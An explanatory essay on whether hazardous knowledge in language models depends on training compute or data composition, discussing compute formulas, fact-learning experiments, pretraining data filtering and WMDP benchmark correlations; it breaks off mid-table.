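# Does dangerous knowledge in AI models depend on training compute or on training data?

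## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a huge body of writing, and the model picks up facts along the way. Some of these facts are usually called hazardous knowledge, meaning specific information about pathogens, chemicals or computer attacks that could help someone cause mass harm. Researchers who publish on hazardous knowledge measure harmless stand-ins for it, such as the multiple-choice questions of the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, or a whole subject like medicine that they treat as if it were dangerous. Saying that a model "knows" a fact just means that it can produce the fact when prompted, without being given a source text.

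A model may know something dangerous because its training used a great deal of computation, or because its training data contained the relevant text. Suppose two models have the same design and size and were trained with the same amount of computation. The first model's data includes virology papers, while the second model's developer replaced those papers with other text. Measuring computation can't show which model is more dangerous, because the amount is the same for both, even if the models turn out to know different things about viruses.

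In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models similar to this pair. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One got the full data, and the others got data without most of the documents on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications).

### What the compute figure counts

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits text into before training. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, not the number performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed.

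For language models there is a shortcut. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put the cost at roughly six operations per parameter for every training token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the six: two belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four to the backward pass, in which the training software works out how each parameter should change. So

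training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

and for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained,

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 120 of those chips for a week, if they could keep up their rated speed. The estimate ignores some smaller costs, which hardly matter when comparing two models of one design.

The only thing this formula includes about the training text is the number of tokens, so a token from a virology paper adds exactly as much as a token from a recipe. The formula does not include data composition, meaning what the training data contains, in what proportions, and what its makers left out.

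The two explanations have been hard to separate because compute and data have grown together. Heim and Koessler describe parameters, training data and compute all rising, with compute up about fourfold a year since 2010. This is partly because developers often follow a rule of thumb of about twenty training tokens per parameter. Training compute for a model with N parameters is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Most of the extra tokens come from the web. Suppose that one token in 100,000 concerns laboratory virology (the number is invented). A run on 550 billion tokens then includes 5.5 million virology tokens, and a run on ten times as much text includes 55 million. If the larger model answers more questions about viruses, the cause could be the extra compute or the extra virology text.

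### Loss, filtering and fine-tuning

Most of the relevant experiments report loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%.

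Loss is useful because researchers can compute it separately for each subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compare loss on medical articles with loss on biology articles and on a general set drawn from other fields. They use loss as a proxy for capability because their smaller models did too poorly on exam questions to show any difference. However, a low loss on medical text does not establish that a model has learned any particular medical fact.

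Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and uses a broad mass of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. A developer could therefore add a subject by fine-tuning while adding little to the model's total training compute.

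Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before pretraining begins. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, searched documents for terms on a blocklist, and in the two-stage version of their filter, a trained classifier then judged the documents that the search had caught. To see whether a filter works, researchers test the model on the forget domain, which is the subject the filter should remove, and the retain domain, which is everything it should leave intact. Without the retain score, the filter would seem to work even if the model were bad at everything. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models of protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with viral proteins as the forget domain and all other proteins as the retain domain. Rathi and Radford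 try to remove medicine and keep biology, which are harder to separate.

### Two tests that could separate compute from data

One way to separate the explanations is to raise compute while keeping the data mix fixed, and another is to change the data while keeping compute fixed. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) allows both tests. It covers 1,050 models, trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Comparing models trained on one recipe across sizes shows the effect of compute, while comparing recipes at a single size shows the effect of data. At the largest size, random starting values and data order alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some recipes, so a small gap between two recipes may be due to chance. The benchmarks cover general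 knowledge and common sense, not hazards.

Neither test fully isolates one factor. Raising compute on a fixed mix of data normally means training on more tokens, including more hazardous ones. Magnusson and colleagues gave every model 100 tokens per parameter, so their larger models also trained on more text. A stricter test enlarges the model but keeps the training text the same. Maiwald and colleagues did this by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, so the larger models used more compute without more exposure to viral proteins.

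The fixed-compute test has a different problem. When text is removed, the model has to train on something else to keep compute equal. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the removed biology with additional general-knowledge text, and the filtered models scored somewhat higher than the unfiltered one on general knowledge. Filtered models therefore get more training on the text that remains or replaces what was removed, which can inflate their scores on the retain domain.

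The fixed-compute test has given a strong result for computer code, a harmless subject. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) held compute at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and raised the share of code in the data from about 11% to more than 80%. This lowered loss on code tests by more than moving up to the next compute budget with their ordinary data mix did. The pattern was weaker when they repeated the experiment with factual text. They suspect this is because factual material is scattered across many kinds of document and is hard to label. Hazardous knowledge is probably more like facts than code in this respect, so the code result may overstate how much changing the data would matter.

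### Why released models do not settle it

A much cheaper approach is to plot the scores of models that companies have already released against their training compute and see whether the points fall on a line. This is neither of the two tests because, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, released models differ in data, training method and design all at once. A tight line would appear if compute were the cause, but also if data were the cause and every larger run happened to include more hazardous text.

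*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as one of confounding, where a third factor drives both of the things being compared. Its main example is calendar time. Newer models differ in architecture from older ones, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data towards what benchmarks test, so a gain that looks architectural may come from the data. The same worry applies to compute, which has also risen over time. Researchers can't easily correct for this because developers often keep the data mix secret, even for models whose parameters anyone can download.

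A comparison based only on compute can miss much of what explains differences in performance. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) examined 52 open models with documented data. Model size and token count together accounted for 41% of the variation in performance on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Adding the make-up of the data (how much code, mathematics, web text and so on) raised the share to 92%. However, the study chose models with different data mixes, and 30 of the 52 came from the DataDecide grid, including some trained on data with the code deliberately removed. Compute might explain more of the variation among commercial models that all draw on much the same web. The paper also describes its estimates as associations, not proof of cause.

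A correlation can still be good for forecasting, as long as whatever produced it stays in place. This condition matters here because filtering changes the composition of the data, and König and colleagues cite several findings that scaling laws (fitted curves that predict performance from size and data) hold only while that composition stays the same.

### Recalling, reasoning and doing

The answer may also depend on what the model is supposed to be able to do. It can state the temperature at which a certain vaccine must be stored by recalling a fact, but working out from that fact whether a delayed shipment is still usable takes reasoning. Running a cold store without spoiling vaccines takes hands-on skill with equipment, and a person who knows every relevant fact can still fail at it.

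Public tests of hazardous knowledge mostly measure recall. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes biological risk as a chain that starts with an idea and continues through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning. Multiple-choice questions can touch on most of these stages, but they can't show that anyone could carry one out. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to put that knowledge in order.

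There is some evidence that recall and reasoning respond differently to compute. Roberts and colleagues used code as a proxy for reasoning and asked how best to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The best split for factual questions had more parameters than the usual split, while the best split for code had more tokens. They guess that facts take up room in the model because they compress badly. If they are right, two models with equal compute and the same data mix could hold different numbers of facts because one is larger and trained on fewer tokens.

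### Three positions

The strong compute position is that training compute determines what a model knows. On this view, developers all draw on roughly the same web data, which contains dangerous details in fragments that no filter fully catches, so a large enough model will learn them or infer them from related material. There is a precedent in GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. Rathi and Radford recall that it knew some basic French, which it could have learned only from stray phrases in those documents. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is informative because more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. But they don't hold the strong position themselves, and call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

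According to the strong data position, a model knows a specific fact if its training data included text conveying that fact, and otherwise does not, regardless of compute. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis close to this position to reconcile their results with those of other groups. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes only from a small subset of the training documents, unlike a tendency to use toxic language, which requires no precise knowledge and which filtering removes less reliably.

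The intermediate position is that training data determines whether a model can learn something, and compute determines how well it learns it. This position doesn't specify which data is needed. A model might need the paper that reports a finding, or a textbook on the surrounding field might be enough.

These positions differ on how the performance gap on the forget domain between a filtered and an unfiltered model should change as compute rises. If dangerous knowledge depends on compute, the gap should close. If it depends on data alone, the gap should be about as wide for large models as for small ones. On the intermediate view, the gap should widen, because the unfiltered model can use extra compute to learn more about the subject, while the filtered model has little data on it to learn from. Measuring this requires matched pairs of models across a range of compute. Rathi and Radford trained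 such a series for medicine, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues trained one for viral proteins.

The answer affects how much advance warning governments can get. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the companies that supply the computing power, can verify it. If compute predicts specific dangers, a government could learn roughly when models will have a given kind of hazardous knowledge, and prepare. If data composition matters more, the compute estimate indicates only that a generally capable model is coming, and someone has to check what is in the data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, and the opening pair of models is an example. Both used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the 10^25 threshold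 in the European Union's AI Act, and a threshold low enough to cover the one trained on virology papers would also cover the other.

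## How does a language model come to know a specific fact?

A language model usually learns a fact by training on documents that state it. The model has to train on such statements enough times, and it needs enough capacity to store the fact alongside everything else it learns. Extra training compute can allow more repetition and a model with more capacity, but it can't supply a statement that is missing from the data.

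When a model trains on the sentence "The poet Dante was born in Florence" and gives "Florence" a low probability after "born in", the training software adjusts the parameters to make "Florence" slightly more likely there. A single adjustment does little, and later adjustments for other text can undo it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted a few new facts during training and fitted a curve to how the model forgot them. The researchers conjectured that a model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely.

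### Counting exposures

An exposure is one occasion on which training covers a statement of the fact. If each relevant document states the fact once,

expected exposures = share of documents stating the fact × documents read

where "documents read" means all the documents that training processes, counting repeats. The table applies the formula to three facts, with invented shares.

| Share of documents stating the fact | Exposures in 100 million documents | Exposures in 1 billion documents |
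|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (a famous poet's birthplace) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (a certain vaccine's storage temperature) | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten times the data gives ten times the exposures, except in the bottom row, where the answer is zero at any scale.

The tenfold rise assumes that the extra documents resemble the earlier ones. If a developer runs short of web pages and adds mostly computer code, a smaller share of the documents will state the vaccine's storage temperature, even though the model reads more of them. If the share is zero in a sample of the web, a larger sample may still include the fact, because it may appear elsewhere on the web. The formula also leaves out facts that no document states but that a model infers from related material.

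### Does accuracy follow the count?

The classic test is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used software to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then tested models whose training data was public. The largest, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion parameters. It answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and above 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

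This count overstates how often a model sees the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 of these documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Ten "relevant documents" may therefore include only three or four real exposures to the fact.

Questions about obscure things don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly, so removal made little difference. The test didn't hold compute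 fixed, because the removed documents made up about 30% of the data and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The shorter training probably explains little of the drop, since even fivefold changes in the amount of data usually have a small effect on accuracy.

Newer studies find a similar pattern and put model size into the same equation. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system then checked about 8,900 references against library databases. The equation they fitted is

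recall quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are fitted constants. Across 16 models from four families, P and S explained 60% of the variation in quality. Within single families, they explained 74–94%.

Because the two terms add up, a larger model can partly compensate for a rarer topic. In the middle of the curve, ten times the parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times the literature raised it by about 0.08 across families. These figures don't show that size matters nearly three times as much as data, because S is only a proxy for how often the training data covers a topic. A topic with ten times as many papers also has many more facts to learn, so exposure to each fact grows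 less than tenfold.

A language model can sometimes recognize a fact that appeared only once in its training data. *LUMOS* (2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, on facts that appear only once in that data. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 68%. But the models could not reliably produce the same facts without seeing the options, and some of their correct answers may have come from ruling out implausible ones. WMDP questions are also multiple-choice, so a model could get one right without being able to state the fact when asked.

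### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A date drawn at random from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits to store, because 16 yes-or-no questions can distinguish 65,536 possibilities.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 10 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university and other attributes, totaling about 47.6 bits of information per person. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of these people and calculated from the loss how many bits each model had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. None exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. Ignoring the space that names take up, a model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the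 attributes of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures, and about half as many after 100.

The wording of the exposures also matters. When every repetition used the same sentences, the models memorized the biographies, but Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that models trained on such data could answer almost no questions about the people described. Rewriting each biography in many ways fixed this and took up no extra storage in the model. A technical detail that appears only in one paper and its copies may therefore be harder to get out of a model than its exposure count suggests.

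Later measurements have given different constants. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which a model can only memorize, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8. In both cases storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the width a model needs to memorize a dataset perfectly grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset, so a fixed number of bits per parameter may not suit every set-up. Two bits per parameter is best taken as a rough figure for facts that training repeats many times.

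A language model has far more room than a list of dangerous facts would need. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Ten thousand technical facts at 50 bits each would fill less than 0.004% of that capacity.

Storage also doesn't follow training compute exactly. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Only the parameters a token uses add to training compute, but all of them can hold facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, and it stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total. By these figures, it could store eight to nine times as much as an ordinary model trained with the same compute on the same text. Among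 released mixture-of-experts models, Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores on a test of obscure facts, while the number active for each token explained 41%.

### Why a model with spare room may still not learn a fact

Training lowers the average loss over all the data, and each fact competes for storage with everything else that would lower it. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies they wanted a model to learn with seven times as much junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. The useful biographies still got 100 exposures each, so training took eight times the compute, but the model stored about a twentieth as much of the useful material as one trained without junk.

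More repetition narrowed the gap. With 1,000 exposures to the useful biographies, the model trained with junk stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free model had stored with 100. Junk that kept repeating the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model could learn it quickly and easily. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address at the top of a page, which lets a model learn which sources are rich in facts.

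Gu and colleagues found that learning can switch on abruptly. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text and trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. The mixing ratio is the share of tokens from the biographies.

| Mixing ratio | Share of biography facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
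| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. Lack of storage capacity can't have been the reason. If these biographies contained about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, together they would have needed around 15 million bits, while a model of this size should be able to store roughly 140 million.

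Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the space. Suppose that a fact comes up with frequency f in the training data. Using one bit of storage for it lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to f. The same bit could go towards predicting web text instead. Loss on web text falls with model size M roughly as M^(−α), where α is a small positive number, so the benefit of one more bit shrinks as M^(−(α+1)). The fact is worth storing only when its benefit is the larger one, which gives

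threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A small model learns grammar and common phrases first because they improve its predictions more than rare facts do. A large model has already learned most of these patterns and has capacity left for rare facts. The rarity of the facts a model can learn grows as a power of its parameter count. In the experiments, the exponent was about 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

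Mixing ratios of 20% or 30% are far higher than a specialist subject would have in real training data. But the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, not on the size of the subject, so a small set of facts needs a much smaller share. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of tokens fixed but removed almost half the people. Because each remaining person then appeared more often, a model with 410 million parameters went from recalling almost nothing to recalling about 40% of the facts. In a separate test on real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short restatements of the main facts increased the number learned by up to 20 times.

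These results are less certain for large models. Gu and colleagues saw the same jump in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but only in short runs with 10,000 or 20,000 biographies. They also tested released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions about things of varying fame, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each came up in training. The minimum fame at which a model knew a fact generally fell with model size, as the theory predicts. Real data mixes easy facts with hard ones, so a model's knowledge of a whole subject may improve smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) supports the broader idea that models divide their capacity between subjects. Its method predicted loss more accurately than earlier ones by treating model size and data mix together instead of separately.

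The models in *LUMOS* were at least 100 times larger than the model that learned nothing from 3,000 exposures, and they only had to pick an answer, whereas Gu and colleagues required the exact words. These differences may explain why single mentions were enough in *LUMOS*.

### Facts and reasoning respond differently

Roberts and colleagues compared models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. They found that factual questions favour more parameters and code favours more training text. This difference could have reflected how much factual text and code the data contained, so they repeated the comparison with the two shares matched. Facts still needed more parameters, and the number they needed rose faster as their share of the data grew. They had enough compute to run this check only at the smallest budget, so the difference may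 be smaller in large models.

Developers have steadily improved the reasoning of models of a given size, but their recall of obscure facts doesn't seem to have improved. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions, which a model can't work out and has to store. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. In a slightly larger set of models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. If models had come to need fewer parameters for facts, as they have for reasoning, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The 91% is probably too high, because Li threw out questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which builds some of the link between size and score into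 the test.

Other recent results also show that larger models do better on obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked models for every verified answer to questions about little-known facts. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best open model with more than a trillion. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10^18 parameters (the introduction to their paper gives 10^15). That estimate is based on one family of models trained on a single dataset, so it is a poor guide to what a model trained on different data could learn.

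The contrast between facts and reasoning isn't absolute. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line between two points. They suggest that reasoning also depends on memorized material, such as the theorems and techniques needed to solve a mathematics problem.

At a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text, so it can store more facts but gets fewer exposures to each one. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, as does a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and one in 10 million gives the vaccine's storage temperature. The smaller model then gets 100 exposures to the temperature and the larger one gets 10, but the larger one has ten times the storage and needs fewer exposures to learn a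 fact. Their compute alone doesn't show which model is more likely to know the temperature.

### Why rare technical detail depends more on the data mix

Developers can use extra compute to expose a model to each fact more often, to give it more parameters for storing facts, or both. Under the rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter, ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the tokens and 3.2 times the parameters. The vaccine's storage temperature would then appear about 320 times in training instead of 100, and the larger model could also learn rarer facts. This is why larger models learn more obscure facts even when nobody has chosen the data to teach them.

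The exact mix of training data hardly matters for common knowledge. If a poet's birthplace appears 100,000 times in the data, halving the share of literary pages would still leave 50,000 exposures, far more than the 1,000 at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached full capacity. Changing the source of the text makes little difference either. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five datasets collected by different groups, and the rankings of the counts had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. When every developer's data covers the same common facts many times over, differences in what models know come mostly from size and training length, so compute looks like the explanation.

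For a rare technical detail, however, halving its share of the training data might mean 50 exposures instead of 100. In the storage experiments, models trained with so few exposures stored much less than they could hold. The detail may also appear in only one kind of source, such as journal articles or a specialist database. Including or excluding that source could make the difference between zero exposures and hundreds, with no noticeable change in total compute. The high correlations between datasets were measured on trivia questions and may not hold for such details.

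Hazardous knowledge includes both common and rare facts. Much of introductory microbiology appears in many documents, and a large model will learn it from almost any broad dataset. The details most useful to someone trying to cause harm are probably rarer, so whether a model learns them should depend more on the data mix. This is an inference from experiments on biographies, trivia and reference lists, none of which measured knowledge of hazardous facts.

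### Adding specialist data late in training

Developers often finish pretraining with a shorter stage that contains a much larger share of text on chosen subjects, which can change what a model knows using very little compute. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) describes late stages of 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, with about 10% of the examples from a target subject such as medicine or mathematics.

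The exposure formula shows why this is so efficient. Suppose the main run covers 1 billion documents and exposes the model to the vaccine's storage temperature 100 times. A late stage then covers 10 million more documents, 10% of them from a medical collection in which one document in 10,000 states the temperature. That adds 10 million × 10% × 1/10,000 = 100 exposures. The late stage doubles the number of exposures but adds only 1% to the training compute.

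Adding specialist text late in training seems to help most in subjects that ordinary web data covers poorly. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found the largest gains in two such subjects, mathematics and code. Mixing specialist text with general text also worked better than continuing on specialist text alone, and models kept more of their general language ability through later fine-tuning. The gains were in skills as much as in facts, so they don't directly show how well late training teaches rare details.

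The best time to add specialist text depends on how much of it there is. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed small amounts into pretraining and then fine-tuned on the same subject. Repeating the specialist text from the start of pretraining helped when the collection was large enough, but a small collection was better added later. Longer training runs also worked better with a smaller share of specialist text. In both cases, too much repetition made the model overfit, memorizing particular passages at the expense of learning the subject.

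Adding a large share of new facts late in training can also damage what the model has already learned. Gu and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 410 million parameters on a mix that included Wikipedia biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, the model's loss on general text rose so much that they stopped the run after 20 billion tokens, and the model had learned few of the biographies. At 10%, the model learned four times as many facts when they discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often.

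## How closely does hazardous knowledge follow compute across released models?

Among the chat models available by 2024, those trained with more compute usually scored higher on WMDP, the main public test of hazardous knowledge. But their developers probably trained them on much the same web text, so we can't tell from these scores whether compute or data was responsible. The relationship is less clear among newer models, and some of the differences in their scores seem to come from how well they reason.

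### How the WMDP questions work

Li and colleagues wanted a test of dangerous knowledge that they could publish without revealing that knowledge. They first worked out how an attacker might use a language model. Specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security then wrote questions on subjects that such an attacker would encounter, leaving out the dangerous material itself. The questions cover precursors to that material, such as published research that a more dangerous project would build on, as well as neighbouring topics and single components of a larger whole. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The work cost more than $200,000.

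A WMDP score measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into general science (which a safe model should keep), expert material close to a hazard, and the hazardous information itself. Their questions cover only the expert material. A model that knows this material probably also knows some of the hazardous information, if its training data included both. If a developer removed only the most dangerous documents, the score might hardly change, but it would no longer be a good indicator of whether the model knows the hazardous information.

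The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget. That totals 3,668, but one version of Li and colleagues' paper counts 4,157. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what happens after a break-in, and some ask the model to read code. Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't by itself make a model unsafe. They also say that one group of biology questions mostly covers knowledge an unskilled person could readily find online.

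### Two weaknesses of the test

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and picks the longest option for the rest. If the trick works equally well on every question,

score = k + 0.46 × (1 − k)

If a model uses cues in the questions to guess the answers it doesn't know, a score of 60% would mean that it knows about 26% of the answers. If it guesses at random, the same score would mean that it knows about 47%. At a score of 86%, the two estimates are 74% and 81%, so the flaw distorts middling scores more than high ones. Larger models may also be better at noticing these cues, so part of any link between score and compute may come from test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues made corrected subsets of the biology questions for their filtering experiments.

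The other weakness is that the biology and cybersecurity texts accompanying the benchmark may not contain what its questions ask about. Researchers use this removal corpus to make a trained model forget hazardous material, then check whether its WMDP score falls, which only makes sense if the texts cover the same material as the questions. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched the corpus for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

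Even the 46.1% figure for cybersecurity is too high. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one in which the text contained information relevant to the question. In another, the word "special" from an answer about passwords had matched "specially" in a document about Android phone memory. They estimate that the corpus covers 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, but five matches is a very small sample, and they did not inspect any biology matches. The 92.9% figure for biology may also be too high, since a large set of biology texts will contain most long biological words whether or not it answers the questions.

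Despite the mismatch, the answers may still be in models' training data, because the removal corpus is only a small sample of the material on these subjects. But the mismatch does affect what the cybersecurity score measures. One question asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out step by step. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cybersecurity part measures ability in the field more than memory of particular documents. More compute could therefore raise this score by improving a model's general skill with code, even if the model learned no new hazardous facts.

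### The 2024 correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They tested 26 chat models on WMDP and many other benchmarks. For 21 of the models, they used published training compute figures or estimated compute as six operations per parameter per token. They also scored each model's general capability by combining 12 standard benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

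| Part of WMDP | Correlation with compute | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −91.1% | −87.5% |
| Chemistry | −83.0% | −81.1% |
| Cybersecurity | −85.7% | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher score indicated a safer model, which meant that models scored higher on WMDP when they got fewer answers right. The minus signs therefore show that models trained with more compute answered more WMDP questions correctly.

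These are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and ignore the size of the gaps between models. Suppose that someone ranks the models by compute and then by number of correct answers, and writes d for the difference between a model's two places. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. The result is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For 21 models, a value of 0.911 means that a model's place in the biology ranking typically differed from its place in the compute ranking by two or three positions. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the typical difference was between three and four.

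The 91.1% figure is a Spearman correlation, so it measures how closely the ranking of models by compute matches their ranking by WMDP score, not the share of hazardous knowledge that compute accounts for. It also can't predict a planned model's score, because it would be the same whether ten times the compute added one percentage point or thirty.

The wide range of model sizes also makes the overall correlation high. Ren and colleagues tested models including a version of Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion, and a model as small as the first will score lower than one as large as the second on almost any exam. The correlation could be much weaker among models with similar amounts of compute, such as those on either side of a legal threshold. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the biology correlation is wide, from about 0.75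 to 0.97 by a standard approximation, so the differences between the three subjects may be due to chance.

Other results in the same study suggest that hazardous knowledge is not unusual in how closely it follows compute. Scores on QuALITY, a reading test that supplies the model with a long passage, had a 91.6% correlation with compute. The correlation for WMDP biology was almost the same, although QuALITY doesn't depend on remembering virology or anything else from training. Ren and colleagues also found a 96.5% correlation between compute and general capability among base models, which lack the later training that turns models into chatbots. By contrast, compute had almost no correlation with scores on one test of social stereotypes (2.8%). The WMDP results look like those of a difficult general exam, on which models with more compute could have done better for many different reasons.

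### Why shared data would give the same pattern

The table uses invented numbers for five hypothetical models whose knowledge of a fact depends only on how often it appeared in training. Their developers all draw training documents from the same web text, where one document in 10 million states the fact, and the models with more compute train on more documents.

| Model | Documents read | Exposures to the fact | Exposures if E's developer filters |
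|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 10 | 10 |
| B | 300 million | 30 | 30 |
| C | 1 billion | 100 | 100 |
| D | 3 billion | 300 | 300 |
| E | 10 billion | 1,000 | 0 |

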